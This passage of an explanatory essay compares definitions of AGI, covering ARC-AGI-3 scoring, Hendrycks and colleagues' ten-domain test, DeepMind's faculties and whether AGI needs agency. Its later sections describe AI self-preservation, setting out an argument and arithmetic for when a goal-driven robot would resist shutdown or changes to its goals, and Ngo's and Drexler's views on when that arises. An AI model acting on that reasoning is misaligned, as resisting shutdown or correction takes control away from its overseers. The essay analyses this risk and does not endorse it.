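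The scoring roughly measures efficiency in Chollet's sense. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above the human standard. An AI that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game, so a system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

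A typical person would probably score below 100% against the human standard. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it, though many games had six or more successful players. The value of h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so those who gave up have no effect on it.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%. Several generations of models have come out since, so these results are mainly useful as a baseline.

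The foundation's trials also showed how developers can raise a model's score by building in their own knowledge of a task. Researchers studied a few of the public games, then built a harness, which is software that surrounds a model and guides its work. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The official leaderboard therefore excludes harnesses made for the test.

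The foundation takes the 97.1% as proof that models perceive the grids well enough and that their difficulty must therefore be with reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It converted five of the public games into short strings of text, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The comparison is crude because some of the games' original logic is spatial and could not be kept in text. But a harness can also help models perceive the grids, so neither result is conclusive, and part of the gap between people and models may well have been visual and spatial.

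The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even a perfect score would not prove this ability, because short abstract games are a small sample of human skills. The foundation says the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, calls that gap a "moving target", and expects to need new versions as AI improves. According to its earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Each version thus targets weaknesses that AI has at the time, and a system that overcomes them may have others.

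Chollet had already warned in 2019 that nobody had shown whether success at ARC predicts success at anything else. He compared his hopes for it to those of researchers in the 1970s, who expected a chess champion to need planning, learning and most other human mental abilities, though Deep Blue later won without them. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, also doubts that any single test can measure progress towards AGI. He proposes score thresholds for several families of tests, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and judges a system by its worst result in each family.

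### Whether human intelligence is general

The foundation's definition uses people as its model of generality, but researchers disagree about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, denies that it is, while Demis Hassabis argues that it is general because a brain could in principle learn anything computable.

Chollet agrees with LeCun's conclusion and offers evidence for it. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Human intelligence seems specialised for the kinds of problem that human ancestors faced, such as navigation.

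Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and climbing too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but no amount of fitness would help anyone on the surface of Venus. The comparison also gives some support to Hassabis's view, because human bodies evolved on the savannah yet can climb Everest, and human minds have learned linear algebra and the piano.

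The weakest point of Hassabis's argument is its assumption that the brain has enough data. Chollet's table-filling program can also master any game with enough data, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. People stand out because they learn so much from very little data, and they do this much better for some kinds of problem than for others. So LeCun seems right if "general" covers every conceivable problem, while Hassabis has a good case if it covers the problems people care about.

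### What the relativity argument defeats

*The Relativity of AGI*, which dismissed "human-level intelligence" as a sociological comparison, extends the point to every definition that doesn't state the range of problems. It considers defining AGI as a system that can solve any problem. No algorithm can do that, so nothing would qualify, and if the problems are restricted, the definition depends entirely on the restriction. Defining AGI as a system that can learn anything doesn't work either. By the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, because the assumptions that help with some problems hurt with others.

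The paper therefore treats "this system is AGI" as incomplete until four things are specified: a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. To prove that the answer depends on how often each task comes up, it considers a system that does well at one task and badly at another. The system qualifies if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does.

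That is correct but proves little about realistic definitions, since nobody proposes a test with one task. A second theorem is meant to show that tiny changes in the mix of tasks can change whether a system qualifies, but the paper overstates this result. Suppose a definition lets a system fail 5% of tasks and the system currently fails 1%. Disqualifying it would require replacing about 4% of the mix with tasks it fails. Only a system already at the limit can be disqualified by arbitrarily small changes.

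The argument succeeds against the bare phrase "human-level intelligence" and OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans", because neither specifies which tasks count. It partly succeeds against the definition in OpenAI's charter, which specifies a kind of task but not whether to count tasks, whole jobs or wages.

This argument is much weaker against definitions that require success at every task on a list. A system that passes every task passes whatever the mix of tasks. This follows from one of the paper's own theorems, which proves that a system's lowest average score across all possible mixes equals its score on its worst task. The paper concludes that no definition based on a performance threshold can be independent of the mix, but a definition could avoid this by requiring a system to reach the pass mark on its worst task. That would be a harsh standard. Someone would still have to choose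 the tasks, and including one impossible task would put the standard out of reach.

Legg and Hutter's definition is specific enough once someone names a reference machine, because the formula already fixes the environments and their weights. Leike and Hutter had in effect found the relativity result for this case in 2015. Chollet's definition leaves the scope to be specified, and he wrote in 2019 that AGI "in an absolute sense" was an unsound goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's one-sentence definition specifies the tasks (any skill a human can acquire) and the standard (human efficiency). It doesn't specify which human, but "human-level intelligence" leaves much more unspecified.

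## Definitions based on human mental abilities: Hendrycks and colleagues, and Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Chollet's definition leaves the evaluator to choose which tasks count. *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, makes that choice less arbitrary by borrowing the list of abilities that psychologists test in people. It requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which means having both the range of such a person's abilities and the same level of skill in each. A system that scores 100% on the paper's tests counts as AGI.

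### Ten abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a method in which psychologists give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. People who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of facts, so the theory places both within one broad ability. Each broad ability contains several narrow ones, such as tracing a route through a maze. General intelligence, or the g factor, is at the top. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

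Hendrycks and colleagues turned the scheme into ten domains worth 10 points each, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | What the tests cover (points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words (1), comprehension (3), writing (3), English usage (3) | 6 | 10 |
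| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction (2), finding hidden rules (4), judging what others believe (2), planning (1), adapting when rules change (1) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text (2), sounds (2), images and video (4), combinations of these (2) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Linking new information (4), recalling the gist of stories and events (3), exact recall (3) | 0 | 0 |
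| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing words and ideas quickly (6), not making things up (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding images and video (4), generating them (3), visual reasoning (2), searching a picture (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech (4), speaking naturally (3), speech sounds, rhythm, music (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reading, reacting and moving a pointer (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
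| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

For each item, the paper describes the task, gives examples and often names an existing test with a pass mark, but there is no single exam to download. To earn both points for science, a model needs top grades in at least two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American pupils take for university credit. To test whether a model can find hidden rules, Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. A model gets full marks only if it does at least as well as 90% of people.

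The tests of memory storage take longer. A tester gives the model a phone number, a story or a new procedure, followed by 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. The tester then opens a new session, turns off external tools and asks the model to recall what it learned.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals. In return, testers can switch to better tests as they appear and reword questions to catch a model that has trained on the originals.

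A perfect score is harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It requires competition-level algebra, multivariate calculus and a place in the top tenth on Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, which takes more than a university degree. One item requires a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which nobody can produce without tools. They concede that people often need tools to express a complicated mental image, and treat the AI's output as a stand-in for imagination. But the paper doesn't report a total score for any adult, so it is unclear how far below 100% well-educated people would score.

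### What GPT-5 lacked

Of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4, 10 points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Memory storage was the only domain in which GPT-5 still scored zero. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed after training, and it kept nothing from one session to the next. Users could get around this by putting an entire project into the model's context window, which holds the text it is working on. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one is expensive and fails once a task builds up days or weeks of material.

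Memory storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed. In working memory, it earned both points for text but none for sound. It earned none of the four points for avoiding made-up answers, because it gave false answers to more than 30% of a set of obscure factual questions and passing requires an error rate below 5%. It earned speed points only for reading, writing and arithmetic, because it was slow with images and sound.

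In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Laura Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Part of their case was that several apparent weaknesses have the same cause. Leading models did 15 to 40 points better on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text instead of images, so they probably had trouble seeing the shapes. Vision was also improving quickly. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and the later GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while humans averaged 88.9%.

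Khoja and Hiscott had less evidence for their optimism about intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible, and the two expected improvement mostly because of the general trend. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% overall by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast. A model could score just above 95% and still miss almost half the points for memory storage.

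Nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model, and in August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table therefore describes AI as it was in 2025. Newer results exist for some of the abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software. This result is relevant to the item on adapting to new rules, where GPT-5 scored zero, but that item is worth only one point in a hundred.

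### Averages and weakest links

The total score is an average, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Suppose that one system gets full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage, while a second gets 70% in all ten. Which system is ahead depends on the rule for combining the scores:

| Rule | Nine at 100%, one at 0% | All ten at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 90% | 70% |
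| In between (p = ½) | 81% | 70% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 70% |
| Weakest domain (p → −∞) | 0% | 70% |

All four rules are versions of one formula, the generalised mean, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Lowering p gives the weaker scores more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is also zero.

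*A Definition of AGI* warns that the total could mislead, giving the example of the first system in the table, which would have a form of amnesia despite scoring 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the total instead. He argues that mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest one limits the whole system. His measure averages M over every value of p from −1 to 1. It reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (the total in an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

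The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati's measure treats GPT-5's zero on memory storage. The formula doesn't work for negative p when any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. Had GPT-5 scored 1% on memory storage instead, his measure would have put it at about 36%, even though its memory would have been barely better. The plain average would have risen by only a tenth of a point. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But percentages on different tests aren't necessarily comparable, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

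He also holds that an AI that fails completely at memory or perception can't be general. That is plausible for memory, but a blind professor would get zero in visual processing and is still a well-educated adult. Under the weakest-domain rule, the professor's total would be 0%. Under averaging, the professor would lose at least 16 of the 100 points: 10 for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for the visual version of Raven's matrices. A weakness in vision therefore lowers the average more than a weakness in mathematics, even though the domains have equal weights.

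The choice of rule affects statements about progress, such as the claim that GPT-5 was "halfway to AGI". It doesn't affect which systems reach the threshold, because a system can average 100% only by getting full marks in every area.

### Google DeepMind's faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a different list of ten abilities, building on Google DeepMind's earlier levels of AGI. They criticised previous efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for covering too little of human cognition and lacking good comparisons with people.

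Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means keeping track of one's own thinking, for instance by noticing that one doesn't know an answer. Executive functions include planning, holding back impulses and switching approaches. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic ones.

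| Subject | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing | Three domains, 30% of the score | Parts of broader faculties, such as memory and perception |
| Attention, metacognition, executive functions | No domains of their own; planning is worth 1% | Three of the ten faculties |
| Social abilities | Parts of several domains | A faculty |
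| Memory | Storage and retrieval | Learning and memory, including the ability to forget outdated information |
| Speed | A domain worth 10% | Measured separately, because it also depends on hardware and networks |
| Controlling a body | Excluded | Part of generation |

Hendrycks and colleagues' list gives a lot of weight to what people learn at school, while Google DeepMind's gives a lot to how people manage their own thinking. On the first list, GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, which was more than half its total. A list without those three domains could easily have made it look further from AGI, although nobody has published the scores needed to check this.

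DeepMind's evaluation has three stages. First, the system attempts a range of tasks, each testing one faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and be audited by outsiders. Second, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Third, the evaluators calculate what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty. They should also state how uncertain each result is, because a poorly worded task can distort it and the same model may give very different answers when it repeats a task.

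The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total, so there is no need to choose between averaging them and taking the lowest. A system slightly above the median in every faculty outscores just over half the sample on each one, but not the same people each time. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (½¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the true share is higher, but being above the median in all ten is still a stricter standard than being a typical person.

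Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for three hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas are public, so models may have trained on them. Google therefore launched a public contest to build new tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the executive-functions prize with a partner. DeepMind's procedure is more rigorous than the one behind the 57% score, but it has not yet produced a comparable result for any real system.

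### Where the system ends and its tools begin

The two approaches also differ over tools. Suppose an AI writes a diary of every conversation and searches it before answering. *A Definition of AGI* requires testers to turn off external tools for memory tests, so the AI may score zero if the grader counts the diary as external. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the diary could earn full marks. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

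*a bad definition of agi*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the ban on tools as arbitrary. It argues that if looking things up is a workaround for poor memory, then writing out one's reasoning step by step is a workaround for poor logic, yet GPT-5 was allowed to reason this way during the tests but not to look things up. Expense can't justify the distinction, according to the post, because training a model is an expensive workaround too. The post concludes that the definition assumes a single, self-contained mind. As a counterexample, it cites the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which four or five wolf-like animals exchange thoughts by sound and together make one intelligent person. An AI made of four parts that are not very intelligent on their own might be just as intelligent as a whole, but might fail if testers switched some of them off.

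The example doesn't show that such an AI would fail, since the tests mostly grade results and allow any number of internal parts. The objection about tools is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason for the ban, since a search engine can supply public facts but not a memory of last week's meeting. But that is a reason to use tests a search engine can't help with, and the diary would contain a record of the meeting. DeepMind's approach seems better here, provided the people in the comparison can keep diaries too.

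### Whether a theory of people can describe machines

Both lists rest on the assumption that categories developed for human minds also suit machines. The assumption is riskier for Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on factor analysis of differences between people. If everyone in a study can recognise their own front door, that ability produces no differences in the scores, so it can't appear as a factor. A list built this way can therefore leave out an ability that all adults share but that an AI needs and might lack.

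A test can also measure something different when a machine takes it. In the dual n-back test, which Hendrycks and colleagues use for working memory, a person follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds and reports when the current item in either matches the one two steps back. Someone who is good at this probably has a good working memory in general, which helps with many other tasks. A programmer could write a few lines of code that would get a perfect score but couldn't do any of those other tasks.

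Hendrycks and colleagues accept that reasoning tests, which predict how people do on other mental tests, may not do the same for AI. They therefore treat each test as a measure of one ability and give every domain the same weight. They also argue that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to copy. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the correlations between test scores that were the main evidence for the theory they rely on. Their definition is still a sensible checklist of things that people can do, but there is little reason to think that a machine's abilities divide up in the same way.

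An alternative is to look at how performance on different tasks correlates across AI systems. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, describe AGI as whatever makes AI systems that do well on one task also do well on others, by analogy with the g factor. They conclude that the evidence so far points more to "artificial achievement", or trained expertise, than to intelligence. Other studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite found that AI systems' abilities rise with the computing power used to train them, so a common factor might largely reflect the size of developers' budgets. Researchers also couldn't use such a factor to determine when AGI had arrived, because the correlations would stay the same if every system's scores rose by 20 points.

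DeepMind's list relies less on differences between people. Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, and they define each faculty by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. For example, they avoid separating short-term from long-term memory because that division may be specific to the human brain. They call their list a starting point. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and that AI will probably have abilities people lack, as it already does with laser-based sensing.

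Their central hypothesis is that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They say that researchers still need to test how each faculty relates to practical work. One such test could compare models' planning scores with their performance on the longest projects in the Remote Labor Index. If the two were unrelated, then either the planning tests would be measuring the wrong thing or planning, as psychologists understand it in people, would matter less for machines.

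## Does AGI require agency or self-preservation?

A system could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, or outscore every adult in Google DeepMind's sample, and still do nothing until somebody gave it a task. Some people would call it AGI anyway. Others think AGI has to be an agent, by which they may mean any of four things:

- It must be able to act towards goals, choosing one action after another instead of only answering questions.
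- It must have goals of its own, which it would pursue even if nobody told it to.
- It must try to preserve itself, for example by preventing people from shutting it down or changing it.
- It must have feelings or be conscious.

Animals usually have all four traits, which is probably why people treat them as one, but something can have some of the traits without the others. A chess program acts towards the goal of winning, but its programmers gave it that goal, and it won't try to stop anyone from switching it off mid-game. A soldier who volunteers for a fatal mission has feelings and personal goals but is no longer trying to survive. A self-sufficient AI could keep running without people but might not try to.

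### The case for building agency in

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the book for which Legg suggested the name AGI, includes agency in its definition. It describes AGI as software that can solve complex problems in many fields, "controls itself autonomously" and has thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. The definition arguably also includes having goals of its own, but it leaves out self-preservation.

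It is unclear how seriously they meant the worries and feelings. The milder definition in their preface asks for "autonomous self-control" but doesn't mention emotions. The preface also recommends work by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber as a reasonable mathematical account of general intelligence, and Hutter's mathematics deals with collecting rewards and doesn't involve feelings. They seem to have been serious about autonomy, because they judged other projects by it. They called Soar, a long-running attempt to model human thinking in software, a "disembodied problem-solving tool" without real autonomy.

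Few other definitions require feelings. Gubrud said in 1997 that advanced AGI need not be conscious. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, defines AGI partly by its autonomy but treats consciousness as irrelevant to the danger. In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the institute says the danger depends on whether an AI is extremely competent and achieves goals that conflict with people's. Requiring consciousness would also make AGI very hard to recognise, since there is no agreed test for consciousness. Consciousness may well affect how people ought to treat a system, but that is a different question from what the system can do.

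The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more practical reason to include agency. He uses "AGI" for a future agent, or a group of them working together, that can "figure things out, take initiative, get stuff done" and change its plans when they fail. Dozens of experts have to work for years to make an AI that drives a car, while a person can learn to drive with some hours of practice. Byrnes expects that a single AGI design, running as many copies, could likewise learn every job in the economy without being redesigned for each one.

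Byrnes's standard for independence is what human societies have done. People invented language and science, then built microchips and spacecraft, without anyone telling them how. If no one knows how to do something, no one can write the instructions, so a system that only follows instructions can't do it. Byrnes also expects demand for systems that work independently. For example, an investor might want to give an AI some money and ask it to start a company.

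Byrnes doesn't include self-preservation in his definition of AGI, and he leaves open what an AGI would want. His main worry is whether a particular AGI would be trying to help people or harm them, which the definition doesn't settle.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that general intelligence requires both agency and self-preservation. He defines it as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf" and not to serve users. He thinks the world is too complicated for anyone to specify in advance what a machine should do in every situation, so a useful machine has to set many of its own sub-goals as it works. Minai lists thirteen attributes that this requires, including creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals it has generated itself. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all thirteen. In his view, such an agent also needs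 drives, and the most basic is self-preservation, because an agent without it could not succeed in a dangerous and changing world.

The first part of this argument is convincing. If the robot waiter finds broken glass in its path, it should decide for itself to sweep up before it brings the soup. But sweeping up serves a goal that the restaurant gave it. "Internally-generated goals" could mean either steps towards somebody else's goal or purposes of one's own, and Minai's example supports only the claim that AGI must generate steps. His case for self-preservation has a similar gap. The waiter must avoid falling down the stairs to keep serving, but that doesn't require it to resist when the manager switches it off at closing time.

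Minai's definition also gives strange results when used as a test for AGI. A mouse would pass, since he treats animals with brains as generally intelligent, but a system that could do any human job on request would fail if it never did anything on its own behalf.

### General ability without an agent

Many of the definitions in earlier sections depend only on what a system can do. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, doesn't test whether a system wants anything. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality, and puts autonomy on a separate scale. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems", but a system could work unsupervised for weeks on tasks that people had chosen for it.

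Heron, the hypothetical system from the first section that waits for a person's approval after every step, shows why one might leave autonomy out of the definition of AGI. If its operator switched the approvals off, Heron would become more autonomous without being able to do anything new, and it would be odd if changing a setting created an AGI. But if Heron's work started to go wrong after twenty steps without approval, the approvals would have been making up for a missing ability, which a definition based on capability should take into account. Such a definition therefore needs tests of long, unsupervised work, even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

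In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed the most developed alternative to building an agent, in which a large collection of AI services provides general ability. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time, and contrasts it with an AGI agent, which pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

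Translation is Drexler's main example. An ideal translator would know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because texts deal with all of these, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Optimising it for quality and efficiency would remove any computation that did not improve the translation, including long-term scheming. So a system can know a lot about the world, perhaps more than any person, without making plans to change it.

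A collection of services becomes general because it includes a service that develops new ones. If a client needed something that no existing service provided, some systems would work out what the client wanted and ask for clarification, while others would build and test a new service and monitor it in use. The collection could eventually do almost anything without needing any single part to be a general agent with lasting goals. Drexler expects some services, such as self-driving cars, to be agents, but they would be products of the collection and would not direct it.

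Drexler and Byrnes both use "AGI" to mean a unified agent, and Drexler concludes that "building 'an AGI' seems useless, or worse". Someone who defines AGI by capability could say that Drexler has described an AGI that isn't an agent, whereas Drexler would say that he has described something better than an AGI. That disagreement is only about words. The substantive question is whether services could do open-ended work as well as an agent could.

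Drexler thinks people have little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because the stakes are higher than in tactical decisions, speed matters less, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before they act on it. He accepts that people will want AI that plans and acts in the world, and that they may hand over tactical decisions despite the risks where reaction time matters, as in markets and on battlefields. His argument is plausible for a large company with staff who can evaluate advice, but less so for Byrnes's investor, who wants a profitable company and may have neither the time nor the knowledge to supervise one.

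A collection of services might also turn into an agent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a group of AIs could collectively pursue goals even if none of them was much of an agent individually, especially if they were trained mainly to cooperate. Competition between them would make this less likely. Drexler acknowledges that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging when many services work together.

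Since 2019, developers have relied more on single models that can do many kinds of work than on systems trained separately for each task. This makes Drexler's report look dated in one respect but doesn't undermine his main point, because one large model can translate a letter, fix a program and summarise a contract without any goal that lasts from one request to the next.

In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) explains why he doesn't expect AI systems to have drives like those of animals. Evolution selects whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so all of an animal's abilities developed in the service of those ends. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks such as predicting text or following instructions, and the objective doesn't include the system's own survival. Drexler compares AI to domestic animals, which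 people have bred to be useful even where this made the animals less fit for life in the wild. He thinks that training produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a prompt or a role.

This answers Minai's claim that animals are the right model for general intelligence, because animals' drives came from a process that AI systems have not gone through. But Drexler allows for other ways a system could come to preserve itself. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive, and they may copy that behaviour. Self-preservation could also come from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), from designs that maintain goals over time, or from economic pressure. He thinks developers can reduce these risks by changing the training or the design. Once running, though, a system that learned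 from novels to resist shutdown could be as hard to stop as one with a survival instinct. His argument shows that general ability doesn't require self-preservation, but self-preservation could still be common.

### Why most goals are easier to reach if one stays running

Self-preservation could also arise as a means to some other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that a few intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals. They include staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. A common example is a robot whose only goal is to make coffee whenever its owner wants some. The argument that it would resist shutdown goes like this:

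1. The robot has a goal that extends into the future.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it stays running, because it can't make coffee while it is off.
3. It knows this, because its picture of the world includes itself and its off switch.
4. It chooses actions by comparing their likely results.
5. It has some way of preventing a shutdown that would cost it less, in terms of its goal, than the shutdown would.
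6. It therefore prevents the shutdown.

A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death or a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The same argument applies to a system that is trying to cure a disease or make money. There are unusual exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to be off.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the fifth step. Let p be the robot's chance of achieving its goal if it stays running, q the chance if someone shuts it down, and s the chance that someone will shut it down if it does nothing about it. If it does nothing, its overall chance of success is

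(1 − s)p + sq = p − s(p − q)

Suppose it can rule out a shutdown, but that doing so reduces its chance of success by c, perhaps because it takes time or makes people suspicious. Its chance is then p − c. So it does better by preventing the shutdown only if

s(p − q) > c

Suppose p is 95%, q is 5%, c is 5 percentage points, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone will shut the robot down. For a one-day task, preventing a shutdown gains the robot only 0.9 points, less than the 5 points it loses by resisting. For a year-long task, the chance of a shutdown is about 97%, and preventing it gains 88 points. With these invented numbers, resisting gains the robot more than it loses for tasks of six days or more.

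A short task doesn't remove the incentive completely. If the robot learns halfway through the day that its owner is about to switch it off, s rises to nearly 100% and the robot gains about 90 points by preventing the shutdown. But if people reliably notice resistance and respond by cancelling the whole project, c, which is what the robot loses by resisting, may be larger than anything it could gain.

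The value of q matters because only the goal has to survive, not any particular machine. If an identical robot will take over the work, q is almost as high as p and the first robot has little reason to stay on. If its replacement will have a different goal, q is low. By the same reasoning, an agent may resist changes to its goals, even changes that wouldn't interrupt its operation.

Drexler points out that Bostrom's thesis applies to systems that act on final goals, not to every system that can reason about them. People often drop this condition and apply the thesis to anything sufficiently intelligent. But an AI translator can work on a novel about a man fighting for his life without trying to protect itself. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Drexler uses this to argue against the idea that self-preservation comes with intelligence,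 since the possible goals include small ones, such as finishing one translation.

Even if all six steps hold for a particular system, they only predict how it will behave and don't define "AGI". If a system could do everything people can do and also let them switch it off, the sensible conclusion would be that the prediction was wrong for that system, not that the system wasn't AGI. Including self-preservation in the definition would make "AGI will resist shutdown" true by definition, so the claim would provide no information about the systems that companies are building. Engineers who made a generally capable system safe to switch off would also, under that definition, have failed to make AGI.

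The Future of Life Institute, which is very worried about self-preservation in AI, also treats it as a prediction about AGI and not as part of the definition. It expects AGI to pursue goals that include self-preservation "by default", but would permit AGI if the developer could prove mathematically that the system will never resist being turned off. This exception would make no sense if AGI had to preserve itself by definition.

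### The size of an agent's goals

Ngo names two conditions for the inference from goals to self-preservation. An agent's final goals must be large enough for things like survival and resources to help with them, and the agent must pursue those things even when this leads to extreme outcomes. He breaks this kind of agency down into six traits, each of which comes in degrees. Without enough of any one of them, the argument can fail:

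| Trait | What a system without it might be like |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands the world in detail but doesn't include itself in the picture, so it can't foresee its own shutdown |
| Planning | It considers only certain kinds of plan, such as dividing a question into smaller questions |
| Judging actions by their results | It follows rules, such as never touching its off switch, whatever the consequences |
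| Large-scale goals | It cares only about things that are small or close in time, so it gains little from running next month |
| Coherence | Its parts have conflicting goals and do not carry out a single plan |
| Flexibility | It carries out its original plan and doesn't make a new one when someone reaches for the switch |

Ngo considers the scale of goals a crucial trait for AI that acts in the world. The arithmetic above gives one reason. A system whose goal is to answer the current question can achieve it within seconds, but if the goal is to increase a company's profits over the next decade, a shutdown at any point in those ten years could interfere. The content of the goal also matters, because a system could have all six traits and never seek power if its goal was to remain under human control.

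Ngo doubts that AI will acquire the six traits of agency just by becoming more intelligent. He thinks AI would develop them only if developers trained for them, intentionally or not. Understanding the world and wanting to change it may seem to belong together only because human ancestors needed both. A language model might learn to answer questions that no human can answer and still have none of the six traits. Ngo compares this to the human visual system, which does sophisticated processing without having goals.

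There are also reasons to expect these traits. An AI that trains in a complicated simulated world will usually do better if it plans ahead, and competition with other agents would probably make planning more useful. Customers will pay more for systems that can work out how to reach a goal without detailed instructions. Some valuable jobs require large goals. An AI running a company, for example, would have to choose strategies by their effects over years, perhaps across the whole world.

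An AI trained in a small environment can still develop large-scale goals. Human ancestors never had to care about distant continents or future centuries, yet some people now spend their lives trying to influence both. An AI rewarded for collecting resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible. Limiting the scale of training tasks is therefore a weak safeguard, and it is safer for a system to have no lasting goals at all, as in Drexler's translation example.

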